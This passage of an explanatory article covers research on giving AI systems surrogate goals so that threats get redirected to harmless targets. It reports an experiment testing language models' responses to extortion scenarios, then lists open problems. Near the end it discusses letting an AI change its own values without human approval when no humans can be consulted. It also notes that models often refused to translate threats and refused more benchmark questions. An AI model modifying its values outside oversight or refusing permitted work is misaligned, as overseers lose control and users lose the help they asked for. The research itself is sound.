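The researchers used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 generated and they then filtered and corrected. In one of them, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for an entry in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend a certain sum spreading rumors about his business. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers asked the model whether the target should give in, and sampled 20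 answers per scenario to estimate how often it would answer yes.

Some models would not give in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to severe and credible threats and ignore silly ones, and then tried four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
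- Fine-tuning, a round of additional training, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as a model had answered the corresponding ordinary threats.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat and respond to the translation, each in a separate conversation.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

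Because the conversations are separate, the model does not know when making its decision that the original threat was harmless. If it knew, it might be less willing to give in.

The researchers measured the squared difference between the probabilities of giving in to the surrogate threat and to the ordinary one, averaged over the scenarios. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed closely by the three-step procedure, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same for all the language models. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to translate the threat.

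Even a small mismatch can matter. Suppose Alice always carries out her threats and Bob gives in to the button half the time. Each threat then earns her an average of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $500 = $250. If Bob gives in to the surrogate threat only 47% of the time, she will prefer it only if carrying it out costs her less than about $415, compared with $500 for the button. DiGiovanni's agenda allows for such a discount, to compensate extorters for the risk that the agent will not take the surrogate as seriously.

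The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The researchers tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, such as a fire in a house containing cash. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the model reasoned in writing before answering, and by more than 10% when it didn't. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on performance in these tests.

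These results suggest that an agent can treat a surrogate threat like a real one without acquiring a new goal. The three-step procedure doesn't require the model to have any preference about burning money, so Yudkowsky's deletion objection largely no longer applies. But the experiment tested only the victim's side. No extorter chose between the two threats, so nobody knows whether the surrogate would have redirected any. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might need less help to follow the instructions or might recognize what the procedure is doing.

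The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or not. A business owner could answer a smear campaign with a publicity campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a threat may involve third parties whom the surrogate threat would not affect. Both problems would be harder for threats of extinction, since there are many ways to resist and nearly everyone is affected.

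### Unsolved problems

DiGiovanni thinks the incentives to accept safe Pareto improvements are only partly understood. The 2024 results assume that both sides commit independently. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds without this assumption, but an agent that moves first may be able to influence the other's choice. An agent might also adjust its demands based simply on whether its counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all, which would undermine the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation.

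The agenda also identifies a flaw in the more elaborate program from 2024. The program offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. Making the offer conditional would apparently fix the flaw, but the researchers have yet to confirm this formally.

The caravan's problem also remains open. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions an agent might have to meet before others will trust it. Under the first, it must make the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part in the agreement. Under the second, which is stricter, it must make the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% of a resource from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that there would be no agreement.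 Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary. If it is, an AI probably has to adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

A safe Pareto improvement may be better for everyone than the way they would otherwise have bargained, but a third option might be even better for one of them. So showing that the improvement beats the default doesn't show that a rational agent would choose it. Oesterheld has raised this issue, which the agenda calls the "justification gap".

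Finally, early decisions could rule out surrogate goals. An AI might hastily commit itself to a demand incompatible with them. Its developers might also forbid it to change its values without human approval, which is a natural precaution and would prevent the deletion Yudkowsky feared. But if a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, and expects this to add very little risk. The developers would have to trust the AI to apply the exception honestly when nobody could check. They could avoid this by giving the AI a surrogate goal from the start.
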